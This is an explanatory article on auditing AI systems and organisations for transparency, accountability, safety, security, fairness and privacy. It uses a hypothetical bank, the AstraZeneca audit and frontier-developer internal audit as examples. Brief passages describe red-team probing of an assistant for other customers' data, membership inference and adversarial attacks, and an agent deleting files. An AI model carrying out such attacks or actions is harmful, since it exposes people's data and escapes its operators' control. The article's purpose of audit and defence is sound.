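# Auditing Organisations for Trustworthy AI: Transparency, Accountability, Safety, Security, Ethics and Privacy

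## What an AI audit is and the six properties it examines

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, against stated requirements. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports a conclusion. Companies commission audits of their own systems, some laws require them, and researchers and journalists carry out others on their own initiative. Most readers of an audit are people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, investors, regulators or firms deciding whether to buy a system.

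Auditing is much older than AI. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and safety auditing to the workplaces of the Industrial Revolution. Social scientists also used "audit" for a kind of field experiment. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés under different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back than those with black-sounding names. AI auditing has inherited both traditions. Some auditors feed a system varied inputs and study the outputs, while others examine how a company develops, tests and supervises its systems. A company that announces an "AI audit" could currently mean either. Mökander finds that the two groups of auditors rarely talk to each other and argues that a workable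 audit needs both approaches.

A model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples, called training data. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to take actions, such as changing a record or sending a message, with little human direction. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) interpret the European Union's legal definition of AI as covering even a simple logistic regression, a statistical formula that lenders used long before anyone discussed AI governance.

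### A bank with two AI systems

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. The first is a credit-scoring model, which the bank's data-science team trained on past borrowers' repayment records. Loan officers use its scores when deciding whether to accept an applicant. The second is a customer assistant that answers questions in a chat window. It can also look up a balance or block a lost card, so it counts as a simple agent. The assistant uses a language model, which has learned to produce text from very large amounts of text. The bank pays another company to use this model instead of training its own, and a cloud firm hosts the assistant.

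The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The bank is both the developer and the deployer of the credit model. For the assistant, the bank is the deployer and the language-model company is the developer of the underlying model.

Five teams inside the bank are involved in this. Data science builds and updates the credit model. The security team defends both systems against intruders, and the privacy team decides which personal data the systems may use and for how long. The legal team interprets the law and negotiates with the two suppliers. Internal audit checks the other four teams and doesn't build anything itself.

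### The parts of an audit

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it shows that the subject fulfils the criteria. The credit model can illustrate why each part of that definition matters.

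The subject is whatever the auditor examines, within stated limits of place, activity and time. In this example, it is all changes to the bank's credit model over the past year. A criterion is a requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence. It may come from a law, a standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Suppose the bank's policy requires someone outside the data-science team to approve every change before it goes live. Evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and that the auditor can verify. The auditor takes the approval forms for 20 of the 140 changes and compares their dates with the server's log. Three of the changes went live before anyone signed. The result of comparing evidence with a criterion is called a finding, and this one is a finding of nonconformity. The auditor then weighs all the findings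 together to reach a conclusion, which here is that staff do not reliably follow the bank's approval rule.

The auditor in this example read twenty forms and knows nothing directly about the other 120. Auditors have limited time and money, so they check a sample, and ISO ties the confidence a conclusion deserves to how well the auditor chose that sample. Assurance is the justified confidence of people who must rely on the audit. Usage varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and "assurance" for the whole activity, including process checks, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

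A vague criterion can undermine an audit. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores and reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that analysts can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data when they haven't agreed on a definition of fairness.

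Several other activities resemble audits and often provide evidence for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. If the data scientists find that the credit model predicts default correctly in 91% of cases, they have evaluated it. An auditor would also ask who measured this result, on which borrowers, and what accuracy the bank requires.

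In a red-team test, people attack the system themselves, for example by trying to coax the assistant into revealing a stranger's balance. Success shows that the weakness is real, but failure is little evidence of security because the next attacker may be more inventive. The board also can't learn from either result whether the bank repairs what its testers find. In an impact assessment, the organisation sets out before launch whom a system could affect and how badly. An auditor may later compare that forecast with what happened.

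*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. It uses "certification" more narrowly, for a third party's formal statement of conformity, which is one possible outcome of an assessment. An audit often comes before a certificate, but many audits end without one. The vocabulary also states that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

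### Who audits, and what they audit

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. The bank's own audit team might examine the credit model, for example. According to ISO/IEC, an audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works under the bank's control. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest as a customer or user, as when the bank inspects the language-model company before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to neither the audited organisation nor its customers.

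Regulators are hard to place in this scheme. ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, while ISO/IEC gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, because they represent users. The label matters less than what the examiner stands to gain or lose from the result. Outsiders tend to discount internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). But internal teams can usually inspect training data and the inner workings of a model, while outside researchers can often only send inputs and read outputs.

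An audit can examine a model, the system around it, or the organisation. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes an audit at each level (model, application and governance audits) and argues that they give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them. At the bank, for example, a test of the credit model on past borrowers might find it accurate. The system around the model could still fail because the software feeds it last year's incomes or because loan officers treat a borderline score as a refusal. Even if both work well today, the organisation could fail if no one is responsible for noticing when they stop. An audit of the whole organisation therefore covers staff, records and decisions as well as software.

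Most measurement covers only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an earlier count in which over 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. The paper itself reviews 58 publications on audits of how AI components and systems fit together, but some authors still treated the two as the same. One team said it had audited AI systems that classify melanoma, but reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model detects. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

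### The six properties

An audit for trustworthiness needs a list of properties to examine, but there is no agreed list. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) starts with six properties that computer scientists already wanted from any system (reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability) and adds seven for AI, including accuracy, fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Kowald and colleagues list six requirements: human agency and oversight, fairness, transparency, robustness and accuracy, privacy together with security, and accountability. They treat safety as underlying all six rather than as a separate requirement. The European Commission's expert group chose seven requirements in 2019. Davis and colleagues counted 33 different qualities across the 58 publications they reviewed, and a single audit examined 18.

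These disagreements are mostly about grouping. The lists differ on whether safety should be listed separately, though nobody argues that it is unimportant. The grouping matters because a bank that treats security as part of privacy may never check whether an intruder could alter its credit model without touching any customer's data.

The six properties in the table below treat safety, security and privacy separately and put fairness under ethics. Fairness has a better claim to its own heading than most ethical concerns because statisticians can measure it, but someone must first make a moral choice about which notion of fairness to measure. Wing notes that there are many reasonable notions and that some are incompatible with each other.

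| Property | Working definition | A question the auditor asks at the bank | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People who use, oversee or live with the effects of a system can get the information they need about it | Can a refused applicant learn which facts counted against her? | A sample of refusal letters beside the model's logged reasons for the same cases |
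| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the system and have the power to correct it | Who can switch off the assistant at night? | The duty roster, and the record of the last shutdown or drill |
| Safety | The system works without causing significant harm, whether by accident or through misuse | What does the assistant do when a customer in debt mentions suicide? | Transcripts of test conversations, and the incident log |
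| Security | The organisation protects the system, its infrastructure and its data from unauthorised access, tampering and disruption | Could an outsider change the credit model's settings? | The latest intrusion test, with the date on which staff fixed each weakness |
| Ethics, including fairness | The system's purpose, data and results meet moral standards that the organisation has adopted and can defend | Does the model refuse women more often than men with similar finances? | Refusal rates by sex among applicants with comparable income and debts |
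| Privacy | The organisation collects, uses and shares personal data only within limits that the law and the people concerned accept | Does the language-model company keep what customers type? | The contract's clause on retention, checked against the company's deletion records |

Transparency is easily confused with explainability and auditability. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system, and "explainability" to mean making the system's workings understandable to people. A system is auditable if it can be independently examined. The bank's credit model could be auditable without being transparent if the bank gave an auditor access to every record under a confidentiality agreement and told the public nothing.

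Safety and security also overlap. In the glossary of Brundage and colleagues, safety concerns the harm that an AI system causes, including harm that a user intends, and security concerns protecting the system itself and its surroundings. If an intruder takes over the assistant and uses it to defraud customers, both have failed.

### Interfaces

Two rows of the table raise problems that a single team could not resolve. To compare refusal rates by sex, the auditor needs to know each applicant's sex, which the privacy team may have told the data science team never to collect. To find out whether the language-model company keeps customers' messages, the auditor needs another firm's records. Both are interfaces, meaning points where work on one property, or by one party, changes what must be done for another property or by another party.

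The problem concerning applicants' sex arises at the interface between two properties, privacy and fairness. It would exist even if the bank did everything itself, because a measure that protects privacy removes the evidence needed to assess fairness. The problem concerning customers' messages arises at the interface between parties. Nobody disputes what privacy requires, but the bank made the promise to the customer and another company holds the data. One event can involve both kinds of interface. If the cloud firm starts logging every conversation to catch intruders, it improves security but reduces privacy, and the bank's privacy team may not hear of it.

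The idea has a long history in engineering. Davis and colleagues open with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration: the company updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in handling the resulting errors. For AI, they distinguish integration between the components of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between several systems. They also report a case similar to the bank's. Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost access without warning to Claude, Anthropic's language model. This disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

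Cases like these suggest that the hardest problems in auditing AI lie at the interfaces between properties, and between the parties responsible for them, rather than inside any one property or organisation. This claim is plausible but unproven. The review by Davis and colleagues gives it some support. Even among publications they selected for their attention to integration, only about one in ten checked whether the connections between components and systems work together, and fewer still examined who holds authority across them. Where one AI system feeds another, auditors often assessed each separately. But the review's search ended in late 2024, and a shortage of audits at the interfaces shows that auditors seldom look there, not that the worst or most stubborn problems are there. The claim would be wrong, or at least too broad, if audits mostly turned up faults that one team could have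 found and fixed alone, such as a missing log or a server that nobody had updated.

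## What an audit of a whole organisation has to examine

An audit of the whole bank would have to look for faults inside each team and at the interfaces between teams. Auditors in most industries work in roughly the same order. They set the scope, list what there is to examine, work out who is affected, collect documents, interview staff, run tests, write up findings and check later that someone acted on them.

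*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adapts this order to AI, borrowing from aviation, medical devices and finance. The procedure has five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection), and the documents from all five make up the audit report. A company's own staff apply it to one product before launch, because outside auditors tend to arrive after release. The paper illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy and two invented clients, and reports no results from a real audit.

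*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes an AI audit of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca in late 2021. The two researchers followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit, joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit and an outside firm carried it out, using the company's own ethics principles as the criteria. The auditors reviewed governance across the company and then examined selected projects in depth. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, but nobody tested a model. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research, which is a reason for caution about any favourable conclusions, but less so about the difficulties the researchers report.

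### Deciding what to audit

Scoping starts from the reason for the audit, the criteria and an account of what each product is for. It should produce a written statement of what the audit covers and, in Raji and colleagues' procedure, an ethical review of the intended use. Scoping often goes wrong because people disagree about what counts as AI. AstraZeneca's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would impose new rules on methods they had used for years. One manager objected, "We are not doing any AI projects," and said the work was only large-scale analytics with standard techniques. The bank's data scientists could say the same about the credit model.

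AstraZeneca gave up on defining AI and listed examples instead. Its rules covered an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial, because that test informs decisions that affect people, but not a statistical test that an analyst runs while exploring data. The company then graded the systems covered as low, medium or high risk.

Examples help a manager who has one system in mind, but an auditor needs an inventory of all the systems. Staff can compile one from purchasing records, software lists and each team's account of what it uses. AstraZeneca had no inventory, so its auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for in-depth review. Managers who choose the sample can leave out a project that worries them without the auditor being able to tell.

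Raji and colleagues deliberately left aside the question of which systems to audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) answers it with a method from corporate auditing. The auditor takes a serious risk, traces the steps that would lead to the harm, and marks each point where a control ought to stop it. Each control becomes a candidate for audit. If the risk is that criminals use a model for a cyberattack, the candidates include the pre-release test of the model's hacking ability, the output filter, user monitoring, the incident response team and the decision to release. The board then approves a plan that divides the auditors' time among these controls. The organisation still needs the plain inventory of its systems as well, because a system that nobody has reported won't appear in anyone's account of how harm could happen.

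### Gathering the evidence

To work out who is affected, the auditor needs a description of the intended use, experience with similar products and help from people who know the setting. The auditor should then list the affected groups, the harm each could suffer and how severe it would be. Raji and colleagues use this list in a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and decides which matter most.

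One of their invented clients wants a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its failures would fall mainly on autistic people and on people whose culture treats smiling in photographs differently. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. This step goes wrong when only the developers do it, because people rarely notice their own assumptions. Raji and colleagues therefore want independent subject experts and members of marginalised groups to take part. At the bank, the people easiest to forget are probably refused applicants, who never become customers and have little reason to complain.

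Auditors start collecting documents with a checklist of those that a sound development process should have produced. These include a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was gathered and what it contains, and a model card, which states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet can reveal a problem before anyone runs a test. In the photo-booth example, 77.8% of the training images showed people aged 45 or under.

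The auditor should finish with a file of evidence and a list of gaps. The gaps can be large, because documents are often scattered across teams or don't exist. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to require the product team to write the missing ones, or to write them themselves, which helps the next audit. But a document written for the audit shows what staff remember now, which may differ from what they checked at the time.

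Auditors may have questions about a supplier's AI system that nobody inside the company can answer. AstraZeneca's rules called for robust, inclusive training data, and its auditors could ask how staff had collected and cleaned the data for systems built in-house. When they asked about a system from an outside partner, an employee said, "We don't have access to that data," despite having tried to get it.

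Interviews show how people actually work. The auditor needs access to staff at several levels and enough background to question them properly, and should leave with notes to compare with the written procedures. Gomez and colleagues regard interviews, incident records and similar evidence of daily practice as the only way to detect where practice differs from those procedures. A checklist of yes-or-no questions reveals little, since staff can answer yes to all of them. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, and followed up on the answers. In interviews and meetings, they found that research staff usually understood "risk" as harm to patients, while commercial staff understood it in financial or contractual terms. Staff in parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document that set out the rules under audit. People can also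 be mistaken or evasive, so the auditor needs to check any answer that matters against a record or a test.

### Tests, findings and follow-up

Auditors test both systems and controls. To test a system, Raji and colleagues start from the ranked list of possible failures and choose inputs that might trigger them. For the child-abuse tool, these inputs might be family profiles that differ only in details associated with race or income. The auditors then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

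Gomez and colleagues separate a control's design from its operation, since staff may ignore a well-designed rule. They suggest looking for a documented case in which the company's safety policy stopped or changed a release. If staff can't produce one, the auditor has to find out whether no release ever came near the policy's limit or the policy doesn't restrain anyone. They also suggest checking that the model in use is the version the safety team evaluated.

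A test can also be inconclusive because nobody chose a pass mark beforehand. If auditors find unequal error rates between groups, the engineers will ask how large a difference is acceptable. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and they hope for similar thresholds in ethics.

A written finding should state the problem, its consequences, a recommendation, management's response, an owner and a deadline. In a fictional sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine deletion schedule has erased conversations that investigators needed after an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days, and management agrees subject to legal review. The example shows how one finding can involve both privacy and security. Early deletion protects users' privacy but also destroys security evidence,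 so the security team can't fix the problem alone.

Raji and colleagues end their audit with a repair plan that the auditors and engineers draw up together. They also recommend keeping a design history file, a practice from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. The repairs may be modest. The photo booth, for example, could go ahead with more varied training data and a screen that asks for permission. But the child-abuse tool might stall, or the company might cancel it.

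Follow-up on that plan should produce evidence that the repairs work. Gomez and colleagues ask for this evidence before anyone closes a finding. Otherwise, a finding could be closed on a manager's promise alone. The audit can also become a goal in itself. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the ethics principles with their teams, which was useful, but several interviewees worried about how much attention the audit took. If the auditors never return, a company has little reason to keep its new controls running.

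### Why AstraZeneca's difficulties were mostly ordinary

Mökander and Floridi conclude that AstraZeneca's main difficulties mirrored classical problems of corporate governance. The company had to agree on what its rules covered, apply them across business areas that ran themselves, tell thousands of busy people about them and extend them to suppliers. An auditor of data protection or workplace safety would recognise these problems. AstraZeneca spent more than six months drawing up its principles and another year putting them into practice.

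In a companion account, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) recommend building on existing procedures and holding purchased systems to the same requirements as systems built in-house. If the rules are stricter for in-house work, a manager can avoid them by giving a risky project to a vendor.

Mökander and Floridi co-wrote both accounts of the same audit, but the two accounts don't fully agree on how uniform an audit should be. The case study favours the same legal compliance checks everywhere, with risk reviews adapted to each business area. The companion account questions whether one set of compliance standards can work across countries and sectors, and favours a common risk audit in which local managers justify their own arrangements.

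A simpler explanation for why the difficulties looked so ordinary is that the audit included no technical tests, so it could hardly have run into technical problems. If the auditors had tried to measure the fairness of the system that sorts patients into trial arms, they might have found some hard ones. AstraZeneca also works in a regulated industry that already handles sensitive data, and may have been better prepared than most companies. The case still shows that problems with scope, authority and suppliers can stall an audit before anyone examines the algorithm. Authority over independent business areas and visibility into suppliers are problems between parties, but the dispute over the meaning of "AI" is not, or at least not mainly.

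### Examining products and examining processes

The AstraZeneca audit examined how the company works, so it was what Mökander calls process-oriented. A technology-oriented audit tests the systems themselves. Outsiders can do this without the company's permission, and it is useful for finding unlawful discrimination. It can show that a credit model refuses women more often than men with similar finances, but it may not explain why.

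A process-oriented audit can trace a system's faults to unrepresentative data or careless testing, and can improve systems the company hasn't built yet. But it can't establish what a system does to people over time, a limit Mökander and Floridi acknowledge in the audit they observed. Good paperwork can also hide bad practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but whose staff left known weaknesses unrepaired. Attackers used those weaknesses in the 2017 data breach.

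Language models are harder to audit because one company usually trains the model and many others build products on it. *Auditing large language models* therefore divides the work into three layers. A governance audit examines the processes of the company that designs and distributes the model. A model audit tests the model's performance after its initial training and before release. An application audit tests the performance of a product built on the model. Each audit should use the results of the others.

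At the bank, a model audit might find that the language model tends to invent fees when it lacks the information to answer. The application audit would then check whether the customer assistant does this with the bank's own price list, and a governance audit would examine how the language-model company warns its customers about known weaknesses. The proposal doesn't specify who should carry out the audits or how to make sure that anyone acts on them. These omissions are serious because passing results between layers means passing them between companies, and the supplier may prefer to keep its weaknesses private.

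### How a model can pass while the organisation fails

Suppose a tester asks the bank's assistant for a stranger's balance in 500 different ways, and the model refuses every time. The result is accurate, but concluding from it that customers' balances are safe would be an abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways such a conclusion can fail, and all four could happen here.

The model would keep its perfect score even if the bank had any of four problems. The bank's debt collectors might use an internal version of the assistant that can open every account and that nobody tested, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. The bank might connect a new tool or loosen a filter a week after the test, which they call configuration drift. The model and the login check might each work properly, while the software that joins them carries one customer's login over into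 the next conversation. Or an intruder might bypass the assistant and copy the stored conversations from a badly protected server.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to judge the company as a whole. An audit would cover its digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. Hardware is included partly because training a large model takes a great deal of computing. A company that can't account for how it used its chips may not understand its own activities or may be hiding some of them. Governance matters partly because it helps the auditor decide which documents to trust. For example, a safety report deserves less weight if its writer's bonus depended on an early release.

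The digital systems include models that the company uses internally and hasn't released. Internal tools may have wider permissions than the public product, and a model can cause harm without being released. An auditor who starts from the list of products on sale won't find these models.

The proposal also sets out four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
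- Failures of information security, including theft of a model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that arise from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. This is moderately good evidence that the list covers the harms people have noticed, but not that it covers harms that remain secret or haven't happened yet. The categories also deliberately leave out slow social changes, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

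The scheme is also narrower than the six properties because it places privacy under information security and does not explicitly include fairness in any of its four categories. This is reasonable for a proposal about safety and security, but the bank could not rely on such an audit of its supplier to find out whether the language model treats customers of different backgrounds equally.

A company-wide audit is also much harder than a model test. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of frontier AI still dealt mainly with technical systems and seldom with organisational practices. Their AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence an audit supports, account for this by having the easier audits cover less of the company.

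### Internal audit at a frontier developer

A company's own auditors do much of the work of examining it, and they can return to the same teams year after year. Gomez and colleagues describe four choices that a frontier developer faces when it creates an internal audit function. They assume a chief audit executive who reports to the board, in keeping with the "three lines" model, which separates the duties of managers and auditors. Their paper compares options but doesn't report a trial.

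An audit can examine the model, the technical systems around it, the company's governance, or all three. Model audits give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, and their findings go out of date fastest because attackers keep inventing new techniques. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, can draw on ordinary IT auditing skills, but they can't establish how dangerous the model itself is. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but those findings may not reflect the actual state of the technical systems, as Equifax illustrates. Covering all three is expensive, but it gives auditors a chance to notice when the layers contradict each other.

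A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the company and keep sensitive material inside it, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about how the company works and needs access to confidential material. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent internal head who brings in specialists for particular audits, although each side may then assume that the other is following up a finding. A company can change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later used both employees and outside auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

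Audits should be frequent enough to keep findings current without exhausting staff. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major frontier model release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced. They consider annual audits suitable for governance and stable systems, with repeat audits after serious incidents and short reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software can check logs and access settings continuously. More frequent audits also take safety staff away from safety work, which limits how often a company should be audited.

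The last choice is what information the auditors may see. Organisation charts and board minutes describe what the company intends, and written procedures describe how it plans to do it. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow the plan. Logs, test results and the model itself show what the technology does. Auditors learn more from each kind of evidence than from the one before, and each generally exposes more sensitive material. If a company withholds the last two kinds, auditors can still review its policies, but they can't confirm that the policies work.

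### An evidence checklist for the bank

Gomez and colleagues match each kind of evidence with a test an auditor could run on it. The checklist below does the same for the bank, with separate rows for the interfaces so that no team can assume another has covered them.

| Property or interface | Evidence to obtain | Test | Result that would count against the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Thirty refusal letters and the data behind each decision | Change the fact that the letter gives as the main reason, then run the credit model again | The score barely moves |
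| Accountability | Names of the staff who may stop each system | Ask the night manager to switch off the assistant in a drill | Nobody on duty has the authority or knows how |
| Safety | The incident log and the record of repairs | Repeat the conversations that caused three past incidents | The assistant gives a harmful answer again |
| Security | The approved version of the credit model and the list of people who can change it | Compare the approved version with the live one, and the list with current staff records | The versions differ without an approved change, or a former employee still has access |
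| Ethics, including fairness | The bank's chosen fairness measure, its threshold and the date of adoption | Recalculate the measure from last quarter's decisions | The gap exceeds the threshold, or staff set the threshold after seeing the results |
| Privacy | Deletion requests and retention rules | Trace 20 requests through every database and backup | Personal data remains after the deadline |
| Interface: privacy and fairness | The decision on whether to hold applicants' sex for testing | Ask the privacy and data-science teams separately how the bank checks for unequal refusals | Each team believes that the other has dealt with it |
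| Interface: security and privacy | The retention settings for the assistant's conversations, with both teams' approval | Try to reconstruct a past incident from the remaining logs | The evidence has gone, or the logs hold more personal data than an investigation needs |
| Interface: bank and language-model company | The contract, the supplier's notices of changes and the bank's own test records | Match the date of each change with the bank's next test | The supplier changed the model and the bank did not test it again |
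| Interface: bank and cloud firm | The agreed list of what the cloud firm records and who may read it | Compare the list with the live settings | The firm records conversations without the privacy team's knowledge |

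## How protecting one property can weaken another

Several rows of the bank's checklist exist because teams may not tell each other what they have changed. Better communication wouldn't remove every interaction, because the same numerical settings in the trained credit model determine how accurate it is, how easily an outsider can fool it, how much it reveals about past borrowers and how well it works for each group of applicants. When engineers retrain the model to improve one of these, the others can change too.

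In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed published experiments on how a defence, meaning a technique that reduces a particular risk, affects other risks. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain these side effects.

### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does well on its training data and noticeably worse on new data. The usual measure is the difference between the two accuracies. If the credit model correctly predicts whether a borrower will default for 97% of the borrowers in its training data and 91% of new ones, the difference is 6 percentage points.

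Researchers measure how much a model memorises a record by training it repeatedly with the record and repeatedly without it, then comparing how often the two sets of models get that record right. Suppose a borrower missed payments for a year and then repaid everything at once. Models trained with her record classify her correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 20% of the time. The difference, 0.75, is her memorisation score. It means the model has mostly stored her answer rather than worked it out from other borrowers. Models tend to memorise outliers, mislabelled records and rare kinds of case.

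A model can memorise without overfitting, so a good accuracy score doesn't rule out memorisation. Duddu and colleagues built a small artificial dataset on which a model classified all the new records correctly but still depended heavily on individual training records.

The framework predicts a defence's side effects on other risks from factors that influence overfitting or memorisation, such as the size of the training set, the number of rare cases and the size of the model. If a defence increases one of these factors, it should also increase the risks that grow with that factor and reduce those that shrink as it grows. When a defence and a risk share several factors that imply conflicting effects, an expert has to judge which factor matters most.

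### From adversarial training to membership inference

Adversarial training protects a model against small input changes that cause wrong answers. For example, a fraudster might discover that moving a little money between accounts before applying turns a refusal into an approval. During training, the software searches for the small change to each training record that most misleads the current model. It then adjusts the model to get the altered record right as well, and repeats the search.

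Membership inference attacks work out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. They succeed because models often respond differently to records they trained on, for instance with more confidence. At the bank, a successful attack would reveal that someone once had a loan. If the training data came from a dating app or from patients with a particular disease, it would reveal something more sensitive, that the person had used the app or had the disease.

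Adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker to infer whether a record was in the training data. The model has to fit a small neighbourhood around every training record, so it memorises altered versions of those records, and some records gain more influence over its outputs. This increases the difference between its responses to training records and to other records, which the attacker uses to tell them apart. The experiments that Duddu and colleagues surveyed found a larger effect in larger models, and one proof shows that more training data reduces it.

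The framework is better at explaining this interaction than predicting it. Six of its factors influence both adversarial training and membership inference, and four of them suggest a lower risk. A larger training set, for example, helps adversarial training and hinders the attack. The prediction is correct only because an expert gives most weight to how differently the model behaves on records inside and outside its training data, which is the difference the attack relies on. Duddu and colleagues also state that their factors show correlation, not causation. An auditor can reasonably use the framework to choose which tests to run, but a favourable prediction is a poor reason to skip a test.

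Researchers tested two new predictions about how protecting one property affects another, choosing pairs for which they already had working code. In the first test, they trained a model on census data to treat groups equally, expecting this to make people's data harder to reconstruct from the model's outputs. With ten facts about each person, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 facts, fairness training made no significant difference to the error. The fairer model was also less accurate, at 78.0% against 84.4%. The second test confirmed that explanations of a model's decisions can leak facts about its training data.

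### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy addresses membership inference by limiting how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. Apart from a small allowance δ (delta), adding one borrower's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1 and 20 when ε = 3. A bank that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore reveals very little about how strong the protection is. Duplicate records also weaken the protection, because removing one copy leaves the person's information in the data.

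Engineers usually apply this definition to neural networks by adding noise during training. For each record in a batch of training data, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on that record. Private training then clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a fixed limit, C, to cap each borrower's influence on the model. The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total and uses the result to adjust the model. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier.

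A batch might contain 950 records from a majority group and 50 from a minority, with a noise multiplier of 2. If every gradient in a group had the maximum length C and pointed the same way, the majority's gradients would add up to a length of 950C and the minority's to 50C. The noise in either direction has a standard deviation of 2C. The largest possible signal-to-noise ratios are therefore 950 ÷ 2 = 475 for the majority and 50 ÷ 2 = 25 for the minority.

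The ratio of 25 overstates the minority's influence, because real gradients point in many directions and largely cancel out. If only 4% of each group's maximum pull survived, the ratios would be 19 for the majority and 1 for the minority, so the noise in that step would be as large as the minority's remaining contribution. The model would still learn patterns that both groups share, because they also appear in the majority's records, but it would lose those particular to the minority, such as the meaning of a short credit history for someone who has recently moved to the country.

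Clipping adds to the problem. A record that the model fits badly produces a large gradient, so clipping removes more of it. If these are often minority records, clipping shrinks the corrections that the model most needs to fit them better.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) demonstrated the effect in neural networks that classified images and the sentiment of text. After private training, a model that classified gender from photographs was much less accurate for black faces than for white faces, and the gap was wider than in the same kind of model trained without noise. Duddu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that strengthening privacy with a smaller ε makes the disparity worse. Rare groups can even get less privacy in practice, because models still memorise unusual records more than common ones.

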